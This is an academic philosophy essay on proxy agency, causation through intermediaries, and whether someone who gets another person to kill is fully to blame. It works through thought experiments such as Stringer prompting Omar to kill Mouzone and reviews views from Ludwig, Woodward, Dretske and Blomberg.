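Some verbs routinely apply to people who act through others. A company announces a layoff when its spokesperson reads out a statement, and a man sells his house even if his lawyer signs the papers. Ludwig calls this proxy agency, in which one person or group does something that counts, under the right conditions, as something another person or group has done.

His explanation starts from what he and the philosopher John Searle call status functions. A person or thing has a status function when it can play its role in a social transaction only because the people involved accept that it has that role. This is how a piece of paper can be a twenty-dollar bill and a piece of wood can be the white king in chess. A spokesperson's role is similar. In the simplest case, the group appoints her and gives her a message, and the audience recognizes that she is speaking in her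 role. Nothing she says commits the group if it never appointed her, and the group has not announced the message if she just repeats it to a friend over dinner.

On this account, the principal (the person or group the proxy acts for) must also have acted. The members of the group did so when they authorized the spokesperson. Ludwig calls them constitutive agents of the announcement because their authorization is part of what makes her words an announcement, much as each person standing in a ring around a house is part of what makes the house surrounded. The spokesperson takes only the last step, as the direct agent of the utterance, while the group is the agent of the announcement.

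In *Proxy Responsibility* (2026), Garcia-Godinez treats the proxy more as the principal's equal. His examples are a landlord who sells property through an estate agent and a jury that delivers its verdict through a foreperson. He treats the sale and the delivery of the verdict as intentional collective acts to which principal and proxy both contribute. Neither account requires anyone to perform another person's bodily action, so both are compatible with Aguilar's view that each such action has its own agent.

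We often use different verbs for what a proxy does and what the principal does through the proxy. A client sells something when their lawyer signs for them, and the United States enters into a treaty when the Senate ratifies it. Some descriptions of the proxy's act don't apply to the principal at all. Ludwig regards legislators as proxies for the citizens they represent, but citizens don't vote on a bill when their legislators do.

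I may say that I built my house in 2019 when a firm did all the work. This is more like "Stalin killed Trotsky" than like "I sold a house", said when my lawyer signed for me. A sale goes through because people accept certain acts as transferring ownership, and they can accept my lawyer's signature as readily as mine. Building doesn't depend on what people accept, and authorizing a builder to lay a brick doesn't mean that I laid it. If someone asks whether I built the house myself, I have to say that a firm did. "I built a house" credits me with the result because the project was mine.

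People say that Henry VIII beheaded two of his wives, although "behead" describes a manner of killing as specific as "shoot". This is probably because an execution is an official act, which the executioner performs in the king's name. Mercader held no such office, which may be why we say that Stalin killed Trotsky but not that Stalin struck him.

### How much may the proxy decide?

Ludwig thinks an act can still be the principal's when the proxy decides much of it, but the proxy's discretion limits what the principal does intentionally. Suppose I give someone power of attorney over my investments and tell her to use her best judgment. When she buys shares in my name, I have bought shares, but I haven't intentionally bought those particular shares, because she chose them. I am intentionally handling my investments through her.

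A group can also act through another person. If a club leaves the hiring of office staff to its president, and the president hires John Smith and Mary Jones, the club has hired them, even if its members did not intend to hire those two people and do not know it has happened. As with Hamlet's killing of Polonius, the act is intentional under some descriptions but not others. The president's freedom to choose changes which descriptions are intentional for the club, but the club still did the hiring.

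A proxy may also have authority to appoint further proxies. For example, a legislature may let a committee decide which bills will come to a vote. Ludwig holds that the members who gave the original authorization remain agents of what the later proxies do in their official roles, however many proxies come between them.

On this account, the principal's agency ends where the authorization ends. A spokesperson who announces a policy of her own, without authority to make policy, has not announced it for the company. If the person managing my investments forges my name and sells my car, I have not sold the car, even though the sale may have taken less judgment than a morning of trading. The law may still hold a principal to an unauthorized deal to protect a buyer who reasonably trusted the proxy, but that legal liability does not make the deal the principal's own act.

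The case of a court-appointed guardian shows that discretion and authorization are separate. The guardian may have as much freedom in managing a child's assets as my investment manager has with mine, and may even make the same trades. Yet when my manager trades, we say that I buy and sell, whereas we say that the guardian buys and sells for the child. Ludwig concludes that the guardian acts in the child's name without being the child's proxy, because the child never authorized anyone.

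This makes much depend on authorization, which can be very thin. Ludwig argues that people who join an organization authorize its existing proxies by accepting membership, much as someone can accept a contract without reading the fine print. He recognizes that coerced or insincere members need further treatment. An instruction to do whatever seems best raises a similar worry, because it covers almost anything. Thin authorization may be enough for a sale, since selling something is largely a matter of being bound by the deal.

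It seems less adequate for physical outcomes. If I give a firm money and tell it to put up whatever it likes, wherever it likes, I may own the house, but it sounds odd to say that I built it. The firm's discretion matters here because I could claim to have built the house only if the firm was carrying out my project. Stalin's claim to have killed Trotsky, if he has one, likewise depends on the assassin having carried out Stalin's project.

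### Two assassins with one victim

In *Deviant Causation and the Law*, Bernstein describes a case in which assassin A shoots at Victim and misses. The noise wakes assassin B, whom a different agency has sent to kill the same man, and B shoots Victim dead. A neither authorized B to act nor planned to use anyone, but if A had not fired, B would not have woken and shot Victim, and Victim would have lived.

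A set out to cause Victim's death by firing a gun, and A's firing did cause Victim's death. The result matched A's intention, including the gunshot wound. Yet Bernstein thinks A's shot should count only as an attempt, because the death came about by means other than those A intended.

Bernstein distinguishes chains that replace the planned process with a very different one, such as a stampede of water buffalo, from those that replace it with a similar one. The two assassins case is of the second kind, since one gunshot replaces another and the death is much like the one A planned. But the means still differed, because A planned to hit Victim with A's own bullet, and that bullet missed. Resemblance between the plan and the event is therefore not enough.

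The miss explains why A did not kill Victim intentionally, but not why A did not kill him at all. When a gunman's stray shot starts a stampede, we can say that he killed the man the animals trampled, though not in the way he meant to. We would not say that A killed Victim, because B had a mission of his own before A fired.

We can check this by giving A a better plan. Suppose A knows that B is asleep nearby and what B has come to do, fires into the air to wake him, and everything then happens as A intended. A has deliberately got Victim killed, as Stringer got Mouzone killed, but it still seems wrong to say that A killed him. B is pursuing his own employers' project, and A has not recruited him as Stalin recruited Mercader. In both versions, though, Victim would have survived if A had not fired, so A's shot meets the ordinary legal test for being a cause of the death.

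## Does a free choice by the intermediary stop the first agent from causing the outcome?

Mouzone would have lived if Stringer had said nothing to Omar, so Stringer's words meet the same ordinary test for causing a death as assassin A's shot. Anyone who denies that Stringer caused the death must therefore say that causation requires something more, and that Omar's free decision prevents that requirement from being met. Some philosophers think a free decision has no outside cause, so any causal chain leading up to it ends there. Others think the chain continues but becomes too easily broken to count as causation.

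### Free acts as fresh starts

Libertarians about free will hold that people act freely only when earlier events do not determine what they do. This view allows for causes that make an act likely without guaranteeing it. The philosopher Carl Ginet goes further and argues that an action can be up to the agent and have no cause. If no free action has a cause, Stringer's words cannot have caused Omar's shot.

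Blomberg finds this hard to reconcile with ordinary exchanges such as asking for directions. A passer-by who tells a visitor the way to the station answers freely, and he answers because she asked. Joel Feinberg had already defended this way of speaking in his 1966 essay "Causing Voluntary Actions". On this view, we cause other people's voluntary acts whenever we ask, advise or provoke them and they act as a result. The visitor's question was among the causes of the passer-by's answer, even though it didn't force him to speak.

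A libertarian can accept this. Blomberg imagines that Stringer has poisoned Mouzone's food and that Omar has the antidote. It is up to Omar whether the poison kills, but if he withholds the antidote, the poisoning still causes Mouzone's death. In the same way, Blomberg argues, it is up to Omar whether Stringer's words become a cause of Mouzone's death, and he lets them become one by acting on them. The comparison is imperfect because the poison would kill Mouzone even if Omar were absent, whereas Stringer's words would have no effect without him. It still shows that an outcome can be up to one person even when another person's act is one of its causes.

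It is still unclear how Stringer could put the odds at 0.8 if Omar's decision was really open. Robert Kane, another libertarian, describes "torn" decisions, in which a person feels pulled both ways and forms his own character by choosing. Perhaps nobody could predict such a decision with better than even odds. Blomberg replies that Omar's decision to kill need not be torn. It may come from values he formed through torn decisions years ago, and someone who knows those values can predict what he will do.

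### Hart and Honoré's barrier

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré reached a similar conclusion without relying on a theory of free will. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), they called a fully voluntary act "a barrier and a goal", a phrase Dretske quotes in *The Metaphysics Of Freedom* (1992). Suppose investigators trace a warehouse fire to spilled petrol, and the petrol to a man who poured it out and lit a match. Finding him is the goal because it ends their search for the cause. He is also a barrier because they do not go on to say that the shop that sold him the matches caused the fire.

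This principle may describe causation itself, or only how we choose among causes when we speak. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare summarize it as a limit on "our notion of cause". We do not attribute what follows a voluntary act to an earlier event, even if it would not have happened without that event. So Hart and Honoré accept that Mouzone's death depended on Stringer's words. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, similarly describes their distinction as dividing the factors necessary for an effect into those that count as causes for legal responsibility and those that do not. Stringer's words are a necessary factor whether or not they count as a cause in this sense.

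Whether we count the first agent as a cause seems to depend on what we want to know. Omar's friends, who already know that he shot Mouzone, may ask what set him off. The answer is that Stringer told him about the murder. The events are the same, but Omar's decision no longer stops us from tracing the shooting back to Stringer.

Hart and Honoré could reply that the friends want an explanation of Omar's act rather than of the death. They treated giving someone a reason to act as a separate relation, different from setting off a physical process. Persuading a man is indeed different from pushing him. But if Omar shot because of what Stringer said, and would not have done so otherwise, this relation seems to be a kind of causing. Giving it a different name does not seem to break the causal link.

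The principle also covers coincidences, which makes it harder to read as a claim about causation itself. Suppose an attacker knocks a man down, and a tree happens to fall on him and kill him as he lies there. We would not normally say that the attacker caused his death. Yet the tree fell for ordinary physical reasons, and the man was under it because of the blow. So our reluctance to say that someone caused a death when another event intervened is not evidence that the event interrupts causation.

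A better defence of Hart and Honoré is that they wanted to describe the everyday distinctions that courts rely on, and Anglo-American criminal law has a rule much like their principle. If ordinary speakers would not call Stringer the cause of the death, then there is a sense of "cause" in which he wasn't. This would still leave open whether his words helped to produce the death.

### When causing is fragile

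On the more modest argument, Stringer's words helped to produce the death, but the link was too precarious. The argument draws on an example from David Lewis, who analysed causation in terms of what would have happened without the cause. Lewis writes a strong letter of recommendation that gets someone a job she would not otherwise have got. Other candidates take jobs elsewhere, people meet and marry who would never have met, and generations later a descendant of one such couple dies. Without the letter, this person would never have existed, and so would never have died. On Lewis's theory, the letter caused the death. Woodward (2006) reports in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* that every audience he has presented with this claim has laughed.

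Woodward explains the laughter by distinguishing two conditional claims that go with a causal claim. The first is that the effect would not have happened without the cause. This holds in the example, since without the letter the person would almost certainly never have existed. The second is that the effect would happen if the cause did. On Lewis's theory this is automatically true when both events have occurred, but we can still ask whether it would have remained true in slightly different circumstances. In the example it would not, because if the person's great-grandfather had spent a little less time in the bar where he met his future wife, the same letter would have led to different descendants.

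Causation is robust, or insensitive, to the extent that the effect would still have followed the cause if the background circumstances had been different. Lewis's example of robust causation is shooting someone at point-blank range, since only remarkable circumstances would save the victim. Robustness does not depend on the length of the chain. Woodward points out that we can divide a shooting into damage to the heart, loss of blood flow and lack of oxygen in the brain without making the chain more fragile.

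Without Stringer's words, Omar would have had no reason to kill Mouzone, and this conditional claim holds however free Omar was. But his freedom does cast doubt on whether the words would have led to the killing in other circumstances. Blomberg suggests that a police car outside Mouzone's house might have been enough to change Omar's mind.

Woodward's example of a fragile link also involves an intermediary. Billy has promised to throw a rock at a bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he keeps his promise, and the bottle breaks. Without further explanation, it would be puzzling to hear that Suzy's scratching her nose caused the bottle to break. Woodward thinks this is partly because the link would disappear if Billy had not made his promise, which seems a small change. If Suzy threw the rock herself, a steel barrier would protect the bottle, but we regard adding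 a barrier as a larger change than removing a promise. Woodward also thinks we give particular weight to changes in human choices when judging how fragile a causal claim about human behaviour is. Both tendencies make causal chains that run through other people seem more fragile.

A fragile cause may still be a cause. Lewis counted the letter as a cause, and he used robustness to distinguish killing someone from merely causing him to die. Woodward leaves open whether calling a fragile cause a cause is false or is true but misleading. Fragility might therefore show that Stringer did not kill Mouzone, but showing that he did not cause the death would take a further argument.

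### Where the causal buck stops

Dretske used Lewis's idea to explain why we do not perform the acts that we get others to perform. If Dretske pushes a button wired to a bell, he rings the bell. If he offers Jimmy a dollar to wiggle his ears, and Jimmy wiggles them to earn it, Dretske has not wiggled Jimmy's ears. In both cases he did something that led to the result, so he asked what difference it makes that the "switch" is a person in the second case. He thought the difference could not be that the movement takes place in Jimmy's body, because he could wiggle Jimmy's ears by setting off a reflex, just as we make people blink by suddenly moving a hand towards their faces.

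Dretske answered that causing a movement amounts to doing it only when the movement depends robustly on the cause. Offering Jimmy a dollar is a fragile cause because it works only if he wants the money, believes the offer and has nothing better to do. Dretske distinguished fragility from a low chance of success, since someone who plants a bomb with a randomizing device has killed the victim if it goes off, however low he set the odds. Dretske wrote that fragility has more to do with the number of coincidences along the way.

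This argument concerns who wiggled the ears or killed the victim, but Dretske also made a claim about causation. In a passage Blomberg quotes, he says "the causal buck" stops with the intermediary when the intermediary acts intentionally. According to Blomberg, Dretske would allow that Stringer caused Mouzone's death but deny that he caused Omar's act of killing. Dretske could separate an act from its result because he identified Jimmy's action with the whole process in which Jimmy's reasons cause his ears to move, not with the movement alone. Someone who supplies one of those reasons might then help to cause the movement without causing that process.

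McCann, in *Dretske on the Metaphysics of Freedom*, objects that such a process can be a cause, since pressing a button causes a bell to ring even if the pressing is itself a causal process. He sees no reason why it could not also be an effect. Dretske's view of what an action is therefore does not rule out outside causes of Jimmy's action, and Dretske has to rely on the argument from fragility to do so.

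Others have used robustness to decide which of several people is responsible for an outcome. Usher's (2018) *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation* holds that an agent is responsible for an effect if and only if she is its earliest source of robust causation, through an action that serves her long-term interests. Usher connects this with what he calls teleological control, in which an agent guides events towards a goal by planning and working out the means. In Blomberg's summary, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias instead treat a person as the causal source of a result only if, roughly, that person's behaviour causes it more robustly than any other prior event does.

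Suppose there are ten equally likely sets of circumstances in which Stringer might act, differing in the traffic, the police and people's moods. If he shoots at Mouzone, Mouzone dies in eight of them. If he tells Omar about the murder, Mouzone dies in only five. (Blomberg's original cases have equal odds, but the argument from fragility needs the odds to be lower when Stringer tells Omar.) Suppose also that Omar shoots as well as Stringer, so that his decision to kill Mouzone, once made, leads to the death in eight of the ten. Omar's decision is then a more robust cause than Stringer's words, and Omar is the source.

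But Omar's decision is bound to be at least as robust a cause as Stringer's words, because the words can bring about the death only through that decision. Whenever the words lead to the death, the decision does too. By the same reasoning, pulling the trigger is at least as robust a cause as the decision, and the bullet's entering Mouzone's heart is more robust still. Unless the rule compares only things like people's intentions, it will exclude Omar as well.

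Stringer could score higher than Omar only if he had other ways to bring about the death. Suppose he will keep trying by other means if Omar fails, so that his intention leads to Mouzone's death in all ten sets of circumstances. He now scores ten to Omar's eight. But if Omar succeeds at once, Stringer never uses his other plans, and it is odd for unused plans to make Stringer, rather than Omar, the source of the death. Ann had a similar unused power when she stood ready to press the levers in Tom's brain but never needed to, and it did not make his movement hers. Blomberg notes that such plans might make Stringer's intention a robust cause of Mouzone's death without making it a robust cause of Omar's killing him.

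Usher's rule has the opposite difficulty. Suppose a gang leader's order to a willing gunman leads to the victim's death in eight cases out of ten, and that this is robust enough. The leader is then the earliest robust source. Read literally, the rule makes the leader responsible and the gunman not, although the gunman could have refused.

### Foresight without robustness

These rules measure an agent's control over an outcome by robustness. But an agent who knows enough about the circumstances can control an outcome through a very fragile chain. Suppose a planner has found out which of the ten sets of circumstances is the actual one. He knows a way to get Mouzone killed that works only in that set. He uses it, and Mouzone dies.

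| What the agent does | Sets of circumstances in which it kills | Chance of success, given what the agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| Stringer shoots | 8 of 10 | 0.8 |
| Stringer tells an avenger | 5 of 10 | 0.5 |
| The planner sets off his chain | 1 of 10 | 1 |

The planner's chain is the most fragile of the three, yet only he is certain to succeed. His knowledge does not make the chain robust because, as Woodward emphasizes, whether a causal claim would hold in other circumstances does not depend on what anyone knows. A chain can also be robust without foresight. A man who fires into a crate for target practice, not knowing that someone is inside, may kill that person in eight out of ten sets of circumstances.

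For people with ordinary knowledge, robustness and foresight usually go together. We seldom know the exact circumstances, so we rely on methods that would work in most of them. Woodward remarks that a being with unlimited powers of calculation who knew every law of nature and the universe's complete initial state would have little use for the notion of robustness. Lewis similarly thought that a chain robust enough to predict is robust enough to kill by. He was inclined to say that if you are much better than he is at predicting somewhat fragile chains, then "you can kill in ways that I cannot".

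Blomberg uses an extreme case from the philosopher Alfred Mele against both rules. Diana, a supremely intelligent being in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out from the laws of nature and the present state of the universe that if she creates a particular zygote in a woman called Mary, it will grow into a self-controlled man, Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie will deliberate rationally, decide that a certain act is best, and perform it, bringing about the event. Diana creates the zygote, and everything happens as she calculated.

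Mele devised the case to ask whether Ernie is responsible for what he does, but Blomberg uses it to ask about Diana's responsibility. Suppose Ernie kills Mouzone. Diana's influence on the killing is extremely fragile, since thirty years of weather, schooling and chance meetings all had to go exactly as they did. Blomberg still thinks she is responsible for it, and Mele agrees. Deery and Nahmias would say that Diana merely gets lucky in this case. Blomberg replies that her luck lies in having the opportunity, and that once she knows about it, she can settle whether the killing happens.

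Blomberg also points out that Deery and Nahmias change Mele's story. Their Diana is a powerful goddess who can control many other background conditions and design other agents to bring about the result if Ernie does not. She therefore has robust control, and their rule makes her, not Ernie, the source. The change hides the question of whether Diana needs robust control when she already knows what will happen, which Mele's version raises.

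In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias argue that determinism does not make perfect prediction possible in any world with laws like ours. If they are right, nobody like Diana could exist in such a world. But the planner needs much less knowledge than she does. He may only need to know that the police car has left and that Omar is at home. Blomberg takes another example from an online writing prompt about a serial killer who uses Rube Goldberg machines, which are elaborate devices for simple tasks. A small change could stop such a machine at any stage, but if the killer has checked every stage and the machine works as planned, he has killed his victim.

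### Robustness in experiments

Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, tested in four experiments whether robustness affects people's judgments. In the first, 102 participants watched a player throw darts. Depending on where a dart landed, a computer rolled one, two or three dice, and the player won if the total was at least six. One die wins in 1 of its 6 outcomes, two dice in 26 of 36, and three in 206 of 216. When the player won with a total of exactly six, participants gave higher ratings the more dice the throw had earned, whether they were rating the player's responsibility or how far the player caused the win.

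More dice also made a win more likely, so the researchers tried to keep the odds equal in the later experiments. In the second experiment, football players took free kicks either straight at a moving wall of defenders or in a curve around it. Participants held players who curved the ball more responsible for their goals, even when both methods had the same success rate. The effect was not statistically significant in one small version of the experiment. Participants may also have thought that curving the ball took more skill.

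The third experiment used an exam to deal with skill. Twenty students read about job candidates of equal ability who would face a question on either algorithms or cryptography. Without preparation, a candidate had a 30 per cent chance of passing. Splitting three days of study between the topics raised this to 50 per cent, whichever topic came up. Spending all three days on one topic raised it to 70 per cent if that topic came up and left it at 30 per cent otherwise. If the topic is chosen at random, either plan gives an average chance of 50 per cent. The question turned out to be on cryptography. Among the candidates who passed, the average responsibility rating was about 70 out of 100 for those who had studied both topics and about 53 for those who had studied only cryptography. These averages also include candidates who had studied for five days.

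The students then rated the same candidates in a version where the head of recruitment had overruled the computer and chosen cryptography. Ratings of responsibility fell. The researchers had expected this decision to matter more for candidates who had studied only one topic, but they found no significant difference. People may therefore hold someone less responsible when another person's choice intervenes, apart from any effect of fragility. But the students always gave these ratings second, so the drop could be partly due to repetition.

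In the fourth experiment, 30 students rated responsibility in a similar exam story and another 30 rated how far the candidate's studying had caused the result. Students again rated successful candidates as more responsible if they had studied both topics. But the causal ratings were higher for successful candidates who had studied only cryptography, averaging about 76, compared with about 64 for those who had studied both. Grinfeld and colleagues explain that people judge responsibility from the candidate's point of view before the exam, and causation in light of the topic that came up. Once cryptography had come up, three days on that topic alone had raised the chance of passing by 40 percentage points, compared with 20 for dividing the time between both topics.

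This result counts against the idea that a fragile cause is always a weaker cause. In the exam, the more fragile plan got the higher causal rating because the circumstances happened to suit it. Stringer's words may likewise have been a strong cause of the killing in Omar's actual circumstances, even if they would have had no effect in many others.

Blomberg objects that the experiments do not separate robustness from the agent's ability to foresee the result. The objection is strongest against the dart game, where more dice also made the player more confident of winning, and weaker against the exam, where both study plans had the same average chance of success. Even in the exam, though, a candidate who had studied both topics knew her chance of passing whichever topic came up, while one who had studied only cryptography did not know whether hers would be 70 or 30 per cent. An experiment could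 separate robustness from foresight by adding a candidate who accidentally learns the exam topic in advance and studies only that topic. Her plan would be as fragile as before, but she would know that it suited the exam. If her responsibility rating rose to match that of a candidate who had studied both topics, foresight would be the better explanation. None of the four experiments tested what happens when an intermediary carries out the agent's plan.

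### Choosers that are more reliable than mechanisms

McCann notes that Lewis himself denied that a chain becomes fragile simply by going through other people's actions. Woodward adds that if Billy, like most people, keeps his promises in a fair range of conditions, the link from his promise to his throw is less fragile than the whole chain from Suzy's nose to the bottle. According to Blomberg, agreements and chains of command normally make an intermediary's behaviour robust as well as predictable, and Omar's disposition to avenge the people he loves may be strong enough to do the same.

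An intermediary's choices can also make a chain more robust than a mechanism would. Suppose a shop needs to get a parcel across town by noon, again in ten equally likely sets of circumstances. An automatic delivery tube works in six of them and jams in the other four. A courier can take another street when a road is closed, and can ask around if the customer has moved to a different office. He delivers the parcel in all four cases where the tube jams and in five of the other six. In the remaining case, he decides to go home instead. Overall, his ability to choose raises the number of successful deliveries from six to nine.

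The courier chooses whether to deliver the parcel and how. He might give up, which makes delivery less certain, but he can also find another route, which makes it more certain. Usher's idea of teleological control helps explain the second effect, since someone who plans towards a goal can adjust when the first method fails. Once Omar has decided on revenge, he can follow Mouzone to another city, whereas a bullet that has missed cannot pursue its target. If causation depends on robustness, a gang leader with a loyal and resourceful gunman may have a better claim to have caused a death than a man who fires an unreliable pistol himself.

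## Can the first agent be fully to blame for what the intermediary freely did?

Even if Stringer's words helped to cause Mouzone's death, he may seem less to blame for it than if he had fired the gun. He told Omar something true, and Omar decided to kill when he could have gone home. Blomberg argues that Omar's decision does not reduce Stringer's blame. In what he calls the symmetry argument, Blomberg explains why Stringer is to blame when he shoots Mouzone himself, then shows that the same explanation applies when Stringer talks to Omar.

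### From a finger to a death

The argument starts with what a person directly controls, such as the bending of a finger. Blomberg lists five conditions that are together enough to make someone responsible for an act of this kind:

- she does it freely, and has direct control over it;
- she knows what she is doing;
- she knows what moral significance it has, if any;
- she can feel and understand guilt, indignation, gratitude and similar responses;
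- the desires or values behind it are her own, and do not come from manipulation that bypassed her reasoning.

He does not claim that all five are necessary. He also leaves open whether acting freely requires the ability to do otherwise or only the ability to guide one's behaviour in response to reasons, so people with different theories of free will can accept the list. Blame also requires that the act be wrong and that it show ill will, indifference or a lack of concern.

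These conditions cover only the movement of Stringer's finger. Once he has fired, a bird could still fly into the path of the bullet, so Mouzone's death is not under his direct control. To extend responsibility to the death, Blomberg adapts a principle from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. If someone is responsible for an act that causes an outcome, and she intended and foresaw that the act would, or probably would, cause it in roughly the way it did, then she is also responsible for the outcome and for bringing it about. Likewise, if she is to blame for the act at least partly because she intended and foresaw its result, she is also to blame for the result.

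The words "in roughly the way it did" exclude deviant causal chains, such as one in which a gunman's shot misses but stampedes a herd of pigs that tramples his victim. The requirement that the result be probable is more questionable. A man who fires from a great distance, with a one in ten chance of hitting, is still a murderer if he hits. The principle doesn't cover him, but he may still be responsible, because it gives only a sufficient condition for responsibility. This difficulty doesn't arise in either of Stringer's cases, where the probability is 0.8.

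### The same steps with Omar in between

In Lone Killer, Stringer bends his finger freely and for his own motives, knowing what he is doing and how serious it is, so he is responsible for the movement. It is wrong because he means it to kill Mouzone, and it shows his ill will, so he is also to blame for it. The movement then causes Mouzone's death in the way Stringer intended and foresaw. By the two principles, he is responsible and to blame for the death and for bringing it about.

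In Testimony, Stringer moves his lips and tongue just as freely and knowingly. According to Blomberg, he is to blame for doing so partly because he means his words to get Mouzone killed. His words lead Omar to decide on revenge, and that decision leads to Mouzone's death in the way Stringer expected. If Stringer is a poor shot, talking to Omar may even be more reliable than shooting Mouzone himself. The principles apply again because they do not specify what must lie between the act and the result. Under them, Stringer is responsible for both Mouzone's death and Omar's killing of him, because he intended to cause both.

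An opponent could accept the principles for bullets and poison but make an exception for results brought about through another person's free act. Peacocke made a similar exception for the neurophysiologist who moves a patient's arm. Blomberg calls his principle of responsibility relatively uncontroversial, but it may seem so only because we first think of bullets. The symmetry argument cannot rule out the exception by itself, but the opponent must still explain why a free act should matter when a bullet's flight does not.

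Blomberg rejects two reasons an opponent might give for denying that Stringer is fully to blame. The first is that a free act has no outside causes. The second is that Stringer's influence over Omar is too fragile, to which Blomberg replies that someone with enough foresight does not need a robust causal chain. A more common reason is that Omar's guilt leaves less for Stringer.

### Two people, each fully to blame

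That thought would be right if each wrong came with a fixed amount of blame to divide among the wrongdoers, like a pie. Suppose a murder carries 100 units of blame. A man who commits it alone gets all 100. If he recruits nine willing accomplices and they share the blame equally, he gets only 10, even though he wanted the same death and worked just as hard to bring it about. This is hard to believe, and Blomberg thinks critics have refuted the pie model.

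Finding a second wrongdoer does not reduce the first one's guilt or the reason to be angry with him. Suppose Mouzone's brother is furious with Omar and then finds out what Stringer did. He now has a reason to be angry with Stringer too, but no reason to be less angry with Omar. In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez similarly says that sharing responsibility does not mean that two people hold 50 per cent each. When a gang kills someone, each member is to blame for the killing and not just for his own contribution. The model of divided blame may be tempting because some other consequences of wrongdoing can be divided. If Mouzone's family is owed £90,000 in compensation, each wrongdoer can pay less when there are more of them.

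Blomberg and Hindriks, in *Collective Responsibility and Acting Together*, associate shared intentional wrongdoing with a higher degree of collective blame, because people who share an intention are implicated in each other's will. Stringer and Omar share no intention, since Omar doesn't know of Stringer's plan. But Stringer may do a further wrong in Testimony that he doesn't do in Lone Killer, by leading Omar to become a murderer.

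Blomberg calls a person "fully" to blame when he has no excuse and deserves blame in proportion to the badness that he intended and foresaw. Two people can therefore both be fully to blame without being equally to blame. Each answers for his own attitudes, so Stringer does not inherit Omar's guilt, and Omar is no less to blame than if he had found out about the murder by himself. Stringer can be fully to blame for Mouzone's killing without having killed him, since only Omar carried it out.

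### The act, or only the fact that it happened

Another objection is that Stringer is responsible for different kinds of thing in the two cases. If all actions are bodily movements, as Davidson held, then in Lone Killer Stringer is responsible for his own action, while in Testimony the killing is a movement of Omar's finger. Stringer might be responsible for the outcome that Omar made this movement, but not for the movement itself.

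Blomberg replies that in Lone Killer we blame Stringer for killing Mouzone, and that this includes Mouzone's death, which depended partly on things outside Stringer's body. We may not know which finger he used to pull the trigger, and it would not matter to us. If actions really are only bodily movements, then in Lone Killer too we are mainly blaming him for an outcome.

Yet "he was only responsible for the outcome" does sound like a milder charge. Blomberg explains this with the example of Lamar, an inept bodyguard who falls asleep at his post while someone kills Mouzone. We might tell Lamar that Mouzone's death is his fault. In everyday speech, holding someone responsible for an outcome often suggests that he was careless, whereas holding him responsible for an action suggests that he meant it. Whether someone was careless or acted intentionally does affect how much blame he deserves, but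 Testimony and Lone Killer don't differ in this respect, since Stringer intends the killing in both.

Alfred Mele's discussion of drunk drivers raises a related worry. A driver may be too drunk to control his car when he hits some pedestrians, yet be to blame for their deaths because he chose to get drunk. Mele calls this "second-class" responsibility because the driver inherits it from something he did earlier. Stringer also inherits his responsibility for Omar's killing from an earlier act, telling Omar the truth.

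Blomberg agrees that Stringer's responsibility is inherited but denies that this makes him less to blame. The ordinary drunk driver deserves less blame than a murderer because he was reckless but did not mean to kill anyone. If he had got drunk in order to lose control of the car and kill pedestrians, he would be as much to blame as any other murderer, even though his responsibility for the deaths would still be inherited. Mele told Blomberg that he had not meant "second-class" to imply less blame.

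The comparison is limited because the man who drinks is also the man who crashes, whereas Stringer can say "I didn't do it". That excuse usually works because the person making it didn't plan the act or set it in motion either, but Stringer did both.

Some philosophers would say that Stringer is responsible only for the outcome that Omar killed Mouzone, but is as much to blame for it as if he had fired the shot. Blomberg does not substantively disagree with them. If they are right, the distinction between an action and an outcome may matter to a theory of action, but it does not affect how much blame Stringer deserves.

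### An order, a lie and the truth

Blomberg compares Testimony with two other ways Stringer might get Mouzone killed. In Authority, Stringer leads a criminal organization and orders Roland, a lower-ranking enforcer, to kill Mouzone, and Roland obeys. In Deception, the man Omar loved died in an accidental fall, but Stringer fabricates evidence that Mouzone murdered him. The rest is as in Testimony, including the 0.8 chance that Omar will decide to take revenge and kill Mouzone.

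Stringer seems clearly responsible when he gives the order. Blomberg thinks this is because Stringer's authority over Roland lets him foresee that his words will lead to Mouzone's death, just as knowing Omar's character lets him foresee it when he tells the lie or the truth. Other philosophers think that an order creates a special relationship, which is missing when Stringer merely gives someone a reason to kill.

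David Atenasio holds that one person is morally responsible for another's action only if she has authorized the other to act on her behalf. Eric Wiland assumes that we are responsible only for actions that we perform ourselves or genuinely perform with others. He argues that two people can act together when one takes direction from the other.

Daniel Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, argues that a directive communicates the speaker's intention for the other person, who typically adopts it without deliberating afresh about what to do. In his example, a colleague telephones him at their shared office and asks him to find a document. She sends him to the filing cabinet, then the bookshelf, and finally her desk, where he finds it. She does the deliberating while he searches, and her intentions guide his movements. If Roland obeys Stringer in this way,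 his shooting of Mouzone expresses Stringer's agency as well as his own.

Saba Bazargan-Forward also gives authority a special role. *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability* (Blomberg 2024) discusses Bazargan-Forward's example of an Olympic athlete, Contender, who hires Goon to maim her rival. Goon's promise gives him a reason to carry out the attack and a further reason to disregard most of the reasons against it. Contender reasons about what Goon should do, and Goon carries out her conclusion. According to Bazargan-Forward, this division of labor makes Contender accountable for the attack's wrongful purpose, which is to help her win. She is accountable for the attack itself in the ordinary way, because she caused it.

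Bazargan-Forward therefore doesn't think all responsibility for other people's actions depends on authority. In another of his examples, a drug dealer persuades someone to steal a rival's supply by pointing out why the theft would be a good idea. Bazargan-Forward allows that the dealer may be accountable for the theft as an intended result of this advice. This is close to Blomberg's view of Testimony.

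The table shows what each view implies about Stringer's responsibility for the killing.

| View | The order | The lie | The truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blomberg: he intended and foresaw it | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Atenasio: he must have authorized it | Responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible |
| Wiland: he must have done it, alone or with others | Responsible, if Roland acts under his direction | Not responsible | Not responsible |
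| Story: his intention guides the killer | Responsible, if Roland adopts his intention | No responsibility on this ground | No responsibility on this ground |
| Bazargan-Forward: he influenced the killer | Responsible through influence; authority makes him accountable only for the killing's purpose | May be responsible through influence | May be responsible through influence |

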